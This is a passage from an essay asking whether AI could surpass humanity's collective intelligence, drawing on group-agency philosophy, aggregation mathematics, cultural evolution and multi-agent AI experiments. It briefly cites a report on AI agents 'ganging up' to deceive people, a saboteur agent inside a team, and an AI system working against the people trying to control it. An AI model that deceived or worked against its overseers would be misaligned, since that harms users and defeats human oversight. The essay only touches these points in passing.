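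Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, sets consciousness aside because he thinks it would make his case against group minds too easy. He asks instead whether a group's beliefs and intentions explain anything that its members' beliefs and intentions don't. Suppose that Microsoft intends to develop an operating system and hires Sally. She receives a letter, an office key and a salary. Members of a committee voted to hire her, and other employees wrote the letter and arranged the payments. Rupert argues that once we know what all these people thought and did, an additional intention belonging to Microsoft explains nothing more.

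He accepts that "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" may still be true, just as "The average American family consists of 3.14 persons" was roughly true in 2000 although no family had 3.14 members. This is perhaps the best version of the category-mistake objection, because it explains how people can talk sensibly about what a group thinks even if no group thinks anything.

The obvious reply is that the same reasoning would rule out individual minds, since neurons could in principle explain everything a person does. Rupert answers that each of us has good evidence of having thoughts, and that psychology finds patterns in behaviour that neuroscience can't easily express. Group minds, by contrast, would add thoughts to a science that already posits many. This is a fair answer, but the individual explanation isn't always simpler. An investor who wants to know whether Microsoft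 will release a new product would learn more from the firm's plans and budget than from the thoughts of its many thousands of employees.

Rupert uses an example from animal behaviour to argue that a group can appear to solve a resource allocation problem without having a mind of its own. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, roughly 80% of the animals in the area will often go to the first site and 20% to the second. A single great tit also divides its visits in proportion to the food it has found, so a hundred of them will produce the pattern if each does what it would do alone. Rupert is probably right that the flock needs no mind, but it still eats efficiently. A machine designed to allocate the food better could be compared with the flock by measuring how much food each method wasted, whether or not the flock had thoughts.

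Some defenders of group minds concede that a group's states are of a different specific kind from a person's, a fallback that *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (Rupert 2019) examines. This would not make it easier to compare groups with machines, because if groups think in their own way, one can compare them with people or programs only by what they produce.

### Why the species is a harder case than the firm

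A firm has a board and a state has a government, but humanity has no common procedure for deciding anything. The United Nations takes votes, but these hardly amount to a consistent set of beliefs and goals that the whole species acts on. Humanity therefore probably fails List and Pettit's conditions, even if Microsoft and France meet them.

Other theories of group agency give much the same result. Wringe's *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* (2018) notes that no existing account makes it uncontroversial that the world's population is an agent. Peter French's account requires a corporate decision structure, which the world might have under a single government or a federation. Less demanding accounts are usually meant for small groups whose members can talk face to face. Collins's *Abilities and Obligations* adopts Carol Rovane's view that a group becomes an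 agent when there is a commitment to making its beliefs and preferences fit together, and gives humanity as a clear example of a group without that commitment.

Schwitzgebel's argument is also weaker for humanity than for the United States. His case depends on how much the country does as a unit, and he suggests that humanity as a whole may differ in this respect, although by his method of counting it would have about 27 times as many connections. The philosopher David Chalmers raised a related idea with him, without endorsing it, that a nation's abilities may come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel replied that a rabbit's abilities may also come largely from its subsystems, such as the one that spots snakes. Chalmers's suggestion seems more plausible for humanity than for a nation, because most pairs of people on Earth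 have no dealings with each other.

### What "humanity can" means

People still say that humanity can cure a disease or make the planet uninhabitable. The philosophical literature on such claims grew largely out of moral questions. In 1970, Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people could be responsible for something, using the example of strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger kill another although several of them together could have stopped it. Held thought they could be responsible if it was obvious what to do. Hans Bernhard Schmid uses the same example to argue that this practical knowledge of what to do together, rather than organization, is central to collective agency. On this view, humanity might count as an agent in an emergency where everyone can see what is needed, but the case is weaker for an unsolved problem, where nobody knows what to do.

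Wringe points out that "can" may apply to several people together without applying to any one of them. In his example, a boat is sinking close to land with swimmers and non-swimmers aboard. If enough swimmers jump out, the crew can bring the others ashore. The swimmers have no time to form an organization, and none of them can save the boat alone, but they can save it together. If they stayed aboard, they could hardly excuse themselves by saying they weren't a group agent.

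The German army of 1940 is a more difficult case. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith argued that its soldiers could not have stopped Hitler, because they reasonably distrusted one another and had no way to coordinate. Wringe replies that they could have, in the plural sense of "can", provided that they would have succeeded if each of them had tried in the right way. The disagreement corresponds to the two meanings of an organized group's score. Lawford-Smith asks what people can do with the means of coordination they have, while Wringe allows them coordination they lack.

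Collins offers a definition that explicitly covers humanity. A group that isn't an agent can produce an outcome if each member can play a part in some pattern of behaviour that "will robustly secure" it. The members don't need to know they are contributing. For example, shoppers and sellers can standardize the price of milk while thinking only about their own purchases and sales. Humanity can also bring it about that everyone who is able to touch their nose does so at 4 pm next Tuesday, even though it certainly won't. But fifty philosophers chosen at random can't all hit the bull's eye tonight. They might do it once by luck, but at least one would miss in most similar situations.

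Collins thinks that such abilities belong to the group because they depend on how the members' actions fit together, and because different people could play the same parts. They also explain more than a list of individual actions would. They come in degrees, and whether a group has an ability depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. In early 1989, people together probably had the ability to bring down the Berlin Wall, but not to do so on exactly 9 November.

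The definition works well for touching noses but seems too generous for intellectual work. Suppose ten people want to open a safe and none of them knows the combination, which is 41-7-23. One of them can turn the dial to those numbers, and the others can stay out of the way. This pattern opens the safe every time, so by Collins's definition the group can open it. In the same sense, humanity can already prove any theorem that has a reasonably short proof, because somebody could type the right symbols in the right order. But a comparison of intelligence is meant to measure the difficult part, which is finding out which symbols to type.

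Felix Pinkert's definition would exclude the safe. He holds that a group can act at once only if exactly one pattern of action is salient and every relevant member believes that their own part is necessary. Collins finds this too strict because the milk market works without any such beliefs. Wringe adds that it would let people escape a shared duty by persuading everyone else that the task was hopeless. Both objections are sound, but they concern what a group could or ought to do. What its members know matters much more to how intelligent the group is.

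Another of Wringe's examples suggests a better condition. Rescuers save a drowning crew one person at a time. At the start, none of them knows how they will reach the last person, but they work out each step as they come to it, and they would also have succeeded in similar circumstances. We could likewise say that humanity can solve a problem in ten years if people, starting with their current knowledge and ways of working together, would usually solve it in that time. Humanity doesn't have to be an agent to meet this condition, but we do have to specify how people are organized, which Ngo's definition of a system that beats eight billion people in a year leaves open.

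### Range without a decision procedure

People have also debated more informally whether companies count as intelligent. The LessWrong forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objected, much as Bostrom had in 1998, that organizations are less versatile than a human being. An organization may be better than the median person at something like digging oil wells, he argued, but organizations aren't usually the best at composing novels, playing the stock market or proving theorems. He added that their members' brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

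The post replies that one should judge an organization only on the skills relevant to its goals. An oil company that can't write music has not failed at anything it was trying to do. The post also points out that organizations already own or rent warehouses full of computers. The point about computers is good, but the post's standard for intelligence is too easy to meet. A chess program's only goal is to win at chess, so by this standard it would be broadly intelligent. Muehlhauser's standard may be too hard to meet if it requires one organization to be the best at everything, because no person is.

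AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, argues that corporations can far outdo any individual, but only on work that divides into pieces one person can handle. Its example is that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's general theory of relativity.

The objection about versatility has little force against humanity as a whole, which includes novelists, mathematicians and Einstein. But humanity has no collective procedure for deciding which of them to listen to. A firm usually has such a procedure, though it covers a much narrower range of tasks. Someone who thinks intelligence requires both range and a decision procedure could therefore deny that either a firm or humanity is intelligent.

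Most claims about machines surpassing humanity, including Good's and Altman's, don't require a decision procedure. Even a contest against everyone together needs only some rule for producing an answer. The World team chose its moves by vote and drew with Carlsen, and no one had to establish that the team had a mind before recording the result. On this performance reading, humanity is intelligent to the extent that people solve problems together, regardless of Rupert's and Schwitzgebel's arguments.

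Claims that humanity might outwit a machine, bargain with it or decide how to respond to it require an agency reading, because they treat humanity as having a plan. Suppose a machine with a single set of goals negotiates separately with two hundred governments, each wanting better terms than its neighbours. Even if people were better than the machine at every problem they were set, they could still get a worse deal than if they had negotiated together.

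## How a group's ability grows with its size

A thousand people can clear about a thousand times as much snow as one person. They are also much more likely to include a Finnish speaker, but much less likely to keep a secret. How much more eight billion people can do than one person therefore depends on how the task combines their efforts. The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks this way in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972).

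### How tasks combine people's work

Steiner called tasks like clearing snow additive, meaning that the group's result is the sum of what its members do. Twice as many people can clear twice as much snow if there are enough shovels.

A disjunctive task, such as cracking a code, needs only one success. If each of $N$ people independently has a probability $p$ of cracking it, the probability that at least one of them does is

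$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of cracking a code. Together, ten people have a 1% chance, 1,000 have a 63% chance, and 5,000 have a 99.3% chance. At first each new person adds almost 0.1 percentage points, but later ones add less and less because somebody else has probably already cracked the code. A group as large as humanity can succeed even at tasks that look impossible for each member. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

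A conjunctive task succeeds only if every member does, which happens with probability $p^N$. If 1,000 people each have a 99.9% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that it stays secret is only 37%, and with 5,000 people it is 0.7%. When the result is a matter of degree, the group does only as well as its weakest member, so a roped party climbs at the pace of its slowest climber. People can often avoid this limit by dividing the work, as the three specialists did with the pesticide application.

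Both probability formulas assume that people succeed or fail independently. If all 1,000 code-breakers learned the same method, and the method has a 0.1% chance of working on this code, the chance that at least one of them breaks it is still 0.1%.

The group must also recognize a right answer when one of its members finds it. In a 1932 experiment that AI Impacts describes, Marjorie Shaw found that groups of four solved puzzles much more often than individuals did. This alone doesn't show that the members helped one another. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle alone, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four people will solve it. But Shaw also looked at the suggestions that groups rejected on two problems nobody solved. Most of these suggestions were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them.

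Steiner's formulas give the best result a group could achieve. Its actual result is lower because of what he called process losses. Around 1900 the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann had men pull on a rope and found that eight pulled only about half as hard as the sum of their separate efforts. Some of the loss came from poor timing and some from slacking. In an experiment by Alan Ingham and colleagues (1974), blindfolded people pulled less hard when they believed that others were pulling behind them, although they were pulling alone.

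Communication is another source of loss. A group of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 45 for ten people and about $3 \times 10^{19}$ for eight billion. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Large organizations avoid most of these pairwise links by having people report to managers, but then much of what people know never reaches those who could use it.

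### Majorities and averages

In many decisions nobody can prove that they have the right answer, so people vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority is right. If an odd number $n$ of voters choose independently between two options, and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

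With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and the group would do better to let one randomly chosen member decide. Adding voters raises the majority's accuracy in the first case and lowers it in the second.

Voters who read the same newspapers make the same mistakes, and then numbers help much less. The effect is easiest to calculate for averages of numerical guesses. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ guesses is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

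$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For a large group this is close to $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.2, the average guess of all eight billion people would be no more accurate than that of five independent people. So as a crowd grows, its average can improve quickly at first and then almost stop improving.

### The best of eight billion

The best member of a larger group also tends to be more able, though perhaps not by much. If ability follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that fits people's heights fairly well, the best of 1,000 people will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. The best person in the world would then be only about twice as far above average as the best pupil in a school of 1,000. Doubling the world's population would put the best person another 0.1 standard deviations above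 the mean.

These figures depend on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare. If ability were the product of many separate factors, as the physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 for the output of researchers, its logarithm would be normally distributed. If that logarithm had a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 people would be about 26 times as good as the median person, and the best of eight billion about 600 times as good. Under some power laws, which have even heavier tails, doubling the population would raise the best score by about 40%.

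*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) examined 198 samples covering more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that performance follows a power law. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied that the choice of measure can produce this pattern. Counting prizes or publications, for example, leaves most people at or near zero. Fame and funding also go to people who already have them, so output may be more unequal than ability. A bell curve that fits a million people may still be badly wrong at one in eight billion, so nobody can settle the matter for the best person alive.

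### Whether some groups are better at everything

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this with a general factor of intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained 43% of the variation between groups in the first study.

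The factor also predicted how well groups did on a task that was not used to calculate it. In the first study, this task was a game of checkers against a computer, and the correlation was 0.52. The members' average intelligence predicted the result much less well. The factor's correlation with average intelligence was only 0.15, and its correlation with the intelligence of the most intelligent member was 0.19. Groups scored higher on the factor if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if no one dominated the conversation.

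Other researchers doubted both the factor and its independence from individual intelligence. In three studies with 312 people, Bates and Gupta (*Smart Groups of Smart People*, 2017) found that individual intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from taking turns. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the existing data, found weak support for a single factor, and pointed out that a few groups making little effort on any task could produce the correlations.

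In reply, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups and more than 5,000 people. They found strong support for a general factor, and how well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Their sample is much larger than the critics', though the team included Woolley and others from the original study. A general factor probably exists in small groups, but the importance of individual intelligence is still disputed. These studies tested strangers on short laboratory tasks, so they provide little evidence about how billions of people perform together.

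### Diversity against ability

Choosing the most capable people for a group may not produce the most capable group. Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known argument for this in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). They simulated agents searching for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a ring. Each agent had three step sizes, such as 2, 7 and 11, and checked the values that many places ahead. It moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when none of its three steps led to one.

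The agents in a group took turns, each starting where the last one had stopped. Together, the ten agents that did best alone reached about 92.6 out of a possible 100, while ten chosen at random reached about 94.5. The best agents had similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that a group chosen at random from a large enough pool of candidates will outperform an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. The theorem assumes that no agent always finds the best solution alone, but that at every other solution some agent can find an improvement. In a very large pool, the best individuals are all copies of the single best agent, so adding more of them doesn't help. In the random group, some member can improve on any solution that isn't already the best, though it may be a different member each time.

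The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that these assumptions contain the conclusion. A random group reaches the best solution because the theorem assumes that someone can always improve on any lesser one, and the able group fails because its members are identical. She also gave a counterexample showing that the theorem as originally stated needs an extra condition, and she argued that randomness rather than diversity explained the simulation's results. Daniel Singer (2019) disputed this last point with simulations in which diversity explained the results. Thompson is right that the theorem has little bearing on real committees, whose best members are not identical.

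The simulation is also limited because its rings hold random values, so a rule that works well on one ring has little advantage on the next. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) used smoother landscapes, where skill carries over from one problem to another, and found that groups of the best agents could win. Humanity's diversity should therefore help most on problems that nobody yet knows how to approach.

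### Kasparov against the World

The 1999 game between Kasparov and the World team gives a rare record of a very large group thinking together. In 1996 Kasparov's rival Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an internet crowd that chose its moves by vote. Microsoft, which hosted the new game, wanted a better contest, so it gave the World a discussion forum and four advisers aged 14 to 19: Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Paehtz.

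Kasparov had 12 hours to make each move. The advisers then had 12 hours to publish recommendations with their reasons. Over the next 18 hours, anyone could discuss the position and vote. The World played whichever move received the most votes, even without a majority. People from over 75 countries took part.

Krush, who was 15, found a queen move for the World's 10th move that no one had played before in a recorded game. She persuaded Paehtz to recommend it too, and the World chose it with 53% of the vote. The move opened up the position, and Krush became the centre of the World's effort. She kept a tree of all the variations people had suggested, with the replies that refuted them, so that nobody had to repeat the work. Much stronger players began sending her ideas, including Alexander Khalifman, one of a group of Russian grandmasters analysing the game in St Petersburg.

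The voters followed Krush on every move from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes against all three of the other advisers. On move 18, Khalifman found a subtle pawn move that only Krush recommended, and it won the vote by 43% to 35%. On move 26, her choice won by 42.61% to 42.14%.

By move 50 each side had a new queen, and nobody understood the position well. The chess programs of the time had helped the World for much of the game, but their advice was now worthless. Four moves later, the voters followed Krush again and played the pawn move that threw away the draw. On move 58 her recommendation reached the site late because of an email mix-up, and a different move won the vote, though later analysis showed that the position was already lost. On the next move, a deliberate blunder won the vote, but Microsoft threw those votes out because of ballot stuffing. On October 22, four months after the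 start, 51% of the voters chose to resign after Kasparov announced a forced checkmate.

The World played far better than an average voter would have, but Condorcet's theorem doesn't explain why, because the voters were not independent and most could not have judged the hardest moves themselves. A few dozen people did most of the searching, Krush organized their results, and the vote mainly determined whether the other voters would accept those results. This worked for forty moves because Krush was usually right, but it failed when she made a mistake.

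Kasparov also drew on other people's thinking during the match. He sometimes consulted two other players, and he admitted afterwards that he had been reading the World's forum. He said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

### How larger populations accumulate skill

A chess team starts afresh with each game, but a society can keep what its members learn and add to it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners surpass it by luck or talent. The average skill then changes in each generation by

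$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(\ln N + 0.577)$$

Here $N$ is the number of learners, $\alpha$ measures how much a typical learner loses in copying, and $\beta$ measures how much learners vary. In a small population, there may be no learner who matches the old master, so skill declines. If $\alpha$ is seven times $\beta$, a population needs about 620 people to prevent this decline, and if it is ten times $\beta$, about 12,400. Harder skills need more people to sustain them. The rate of improvement grows only logarithmically with population size, but improvements accumulate over generations.

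Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. On his account, the few thousand people there lost skills such as making bone tools and fitted clothing. In *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) rejected both the assumptions of such models and the archaeological evidence for them. For example, people may give up a tool because they no longer need it.

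Evidence from the Pacific fits Henrich's view better. Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies. Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds. Hawaii therefore had about 250 times as many people and five and a half times as many kinds of tool. Ten societies is a small sample, though, and richer islands may support both more people and more kinds of tool.

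Experiments can control who learns from whom. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) had ten generations of people learn to reproduce a picture with image-editing software, with each generation passing written advice to the next. Performance improved steadily across generations when people could learn from five members of the previous generation, but not when they could learn from only one. By the tenth generation, the worst performers with five teachers did better than the best with one.

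In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Muthukrishna and Henrich argued that most inventions come from recombining existing ideas, gradual improvement and luck, and that lone geniuses matter much less than people suppose. On this view, the rate of invention depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they copy one another and how much they vary. But Derex and Boyd (2016) found that, in a computer game, partly separated groups discovered more than fully connected ones, because people who saw everyone's results all pursued the same solution.

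### More researchers, less growth from each

Over the past century, progress has not sped up in proportion to the number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate that research produces divided by the effective number of researchers. In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity by this measure has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

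The title suggests one explanation, that people made the easy discoveries first. The economist Benjamin Jones gave a related explanation in 2009, that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, so researchers start later, specialize more narrowly and need larger teams. Many researchers may also duplicate one another's work, or expanding the profession may have brought in less able people.

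The way science works may also be at fault. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, analysed 90 million papers and found that in larger fields, citations go disproportionately to already famous papers. They argued that a large volume of new papers makes it harder for any new idea to attract attention. Unlike a shortage of easy discoveries, this would be a process loss in Steiner's sense.

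Part of the decline also comes from the choice of measure. Bloom and colleagues count proportional growth, so going from a million transistors to two million counts the same as going from a thousand to two thousand. Thomas Philippon (2022) argued that productivity in the economy grows by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. Measured this way, research productivity has still fallen, but by less.

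If the figures are falling because the remaining problems are harder, a thousand researchers may still be far better than ten at solving any one of them. If the cause is that researchers duplicate or ignore one another's work, the group itself is performing badly. Both explanations are probably true. A clean test would give the same problem to fields of different sizes, but no one can do that with real science.

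### What changes when the members are copies

Unlike people, copies of one AI model don't vary in talent, so the millionth copy is no better than the first. They also tend to make the same mistakes, much like Hong and Page's clones. But a company can copy its best model exactly, so skills need not die out as they can in Henrich's small populations.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave one model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of software repairs to measure what repetition alone achieves. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every attempt at every repair had an independent 15.9% chance of success, 250 attempts would have solved essentially all of them. Evidently, the model had almost no chance of solving some of the repairs, even with many attempts.

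Agents can also divide the work and exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and giving single agents and teams the same total computation. The teams did 0.3% worse on average, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, the success rate rose from 35% for a single agent to 63% for a team with a coordinator, a relative gain of 81%. On a planning game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and teams whose agents worked separately did 70% worse.

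Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In the planning game, each step depends on the one before. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed the pieces. A team of three assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking supplies that all three could already see, so only the third did anything useful. Messages between the agents also used up part of the fixed budget. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

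Several other experiments found that using more agents gave worse results. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) tested six multi-agent systems built on the older model GPT-4.1, and five of them scored between 2.6 and 11.3 points below a comparable single agent. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Stoica, 2025) sorted the failures of such systems into 14 types, which involve bad design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results.

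These experiments mostly show how to use a fixed amount of effort, but larger groups usually have more effort to use. Eight billion people have eight billion brains, and a company that adds copies of an AI usually adds computing power too. If the task can be divided, a large team could waste half of each member's work and still get far more done than one agent.

Even with extra effort, a team may ignore its best member. Pappu, El and colleagues (*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, 2026) asked teams of four AI agents to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent had the expert answer, yet the teams' errors were about 80% larger than the expert's, even when the others knew who the expert was. The agents looked for a compromise instead of deferring, and the problem worsened as teams grew from two to eight agents. Compromising did, however, limit the damage from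 a saboteur in the team. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their expert once they know who it is.

Pappu and colleagues also report that, on standard AI tests, teams fell 6% to 41% short of an ideal that picks the right member for each question, much like the virtual best solver. Compared with the best single model, teams did slightly worse on four of the five tests and clearly worse on the fifth. When the teams knew which member was strongest on each question, they beat the best single model on four tests.

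AI agents work together better under a clear division of labour than as equals. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents are efficient when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and answers, but tend to struggle when they must treat one another as peers with their own goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested groups of simulated users in four everyday settings, including sharing a budget and placing a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped when the agents shared a budget.

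The best way to connect a group's members also depends on the task. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 2 to 16 simple search programs on 30 mathematical problems. Groups whose members could interpret many of the other members were better at coordinating decisions. When members had conflicting aims, groups of specialists with a few mediators did better, perhaps because the other groups settled on a poor compromise too early.

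Searching for security flaws suits a large team much better, because agents can examine different parts of a program at once. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's experiments, reports that 45 agents sharing a forum found 266 flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working separately found 21 and produced about a quarter as much output. However, about half of the coordinated team's flaws were outside the main folders, and the other agents were confined to those folders. Within them, the cost per flaw was about the same for both groups. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so organizing the agents differently changed what they found.

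In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes the largest of these teams, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. The work divides into many smaller statements, and a program checks every step, so only one agent has to prove each statement and the others can rely on it without checking it themselves. An earlier team of dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, had needed 11 days. But the larger team used a newer model and started with 47 statements that the earlier team had already proved, so it is impossible to tell how much of its speed came from its size.

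## Whether tools, including AI, count as part of humanity

Anthropic's thousand agents wrote their proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because Anthropic assigned it to them. One can describe the proof as the work of machines or of people using a new tool. The choice affects the whole comparison, because a machine that counts as one of humanity's tools can hardly surpass humanity.

People can do more with better tools, so humanity's score on a task depends on which tools it may use. As people invent new tools, the score rises even if nobody becomes any cleverer. Sooner or later the new tools include the machine on the other side of the comparison. Let $h(T)$ be the best score people can reach with a set of tools $T$, and let $m$ be the score of a machine $M$ working alone. If people may also use $M$, they can give it the task and hand in its answer, so

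$$h(T \cup \{M\}) \ge m$$

If people may use the machine they are being compared with, they can always at least match its performance, however good it is. Excluding existing machines from the comparison doesn't fully solve this problem because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, people could in theory reach superintelligent performance on any task by first building a superintelligence and then having it do the task.

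### The case for counting tools

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, use the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps, as an example. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including choosing the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it helps them think. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's work is part of the player's thinking, they argue, so is the button's, since the only difference is that the button is outside the skull.

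Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in the notebook he always carries. They hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. One objection is that a notebook, unlike a brain, can get lost. They reply that brains also fail at times, for instance during sleep, and that a resource only needs to be generally available when its owner needs it. An AI model on a phone now meets that condition for many people, at least while its provider keeps the service running.

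The argument makes it plausible that a person and a tool can form one thinking system, but it doesn't establish whether that system counts as part of humanity or as AI. If Otto's mind can include a notebook, an AI agent's thinking might equally include an engineer whom it emails for advice. Clark and Chalmers do supply a useful test, which is that taking away the notebook reduces what the system can do, much as removing part of a brain would. One can also take away the person and see how much the system can still do.

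In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue from history that tools count as part of humanity. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this power to knowledge and technology, and say that modern humans are in a sense superintelligent compared with people who had neither. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

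Another argument is that AI's abilities come from people. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models with writing, libraries and markets. A large model summarizes and rearranges what people have written, much as a market price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, along with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. A model would then be no more a rival to humanity than a library is. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi restated the view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which rejects the idea that large models are on their way to becoming self-motivated agents.

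In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) find it unclear what "human scale" means as a standard of comparison when human intelligence is already collective. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They say the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was. They regard AI as the next step after language, writing and bureaucracy, and expect future intelligence to come from mixed societies of people and AI agents.

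According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. One of his examples is the Japanese practice of *kaizen*, in which factory workers who received well-chosen information about the whole production process became better at improving their own part of it.

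Weyl's examples are superintelligent compared with individuals, so they don't show whether a machine could outdo a corporation. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, also stress that human intelligence is collective, and conclude that talk of AI surpassing it is mostly hype. Their premise makes surpassing humanity harder, but not impossible. They also say that AI systems do not cooperate, but some AI agents now do so by dividing up a proof among themselves.

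The network scientist Petter Holme replied to Evans and colleagues in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He calls it "a big if" whether human, artificial and collective intelligence can be meaningfully compared. He also objects that groups produce stupidity as well as intelligence, and gives the diminishing returns of science as an example. Collective stupidity might now cancel out collective intelligence, leaving both people and AI agents unable to get much further, though Holme admits that nobody knows whether this is so. He is also wary of promises from people with vested interests, and Evans and both colleagues belong to a Google research team.

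His point that AI need not keep resembling human society weakens the case for counting it as part of humanity the most. Companies that optimize their systems for profit may soon take them in another direction. If AI belongs to humanity because it summarizes human culture, it may belong less and less as it changes.

### The case for leaving AI out

Some programs never summarized human culture. Leela, a strong chess program, learned entirely from games against itself. AI agents can also carry out long pieces of work with little direction, whereas a library does nothing until somebody opens a book. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's systems autonomously found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Farrell and colleagues concede that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities of an agent, but in 2025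 they thought such systems were very far from it. Their description suits a chatbot that helps with a job application better than it suits agents like OpenAI's.

Counting AI as part of humanity also makes it uninformative to claim that humanity is unsurpassed, since no result could refute the claim. According to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the best chess engines have ratings above 3600, while the highest human rating ever is Carlsen's 2882. Engines and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents, but taken at face value, the gap means that Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games. He could draw every game by playing the moves a second copy of the engine chose, but nobody would conclude that he plays as well as the engine.

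Whether AI counts as a tool also depends on who can use it. A company may keep its best model to itself, and a model may refuse a request. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is much easier to control if it isn't meaningfully more capable than people using AI. That follows only if people still have comparable AI help when they need to control a system. A system working against them is not one of their tools at that moment, although other AI systems might be.

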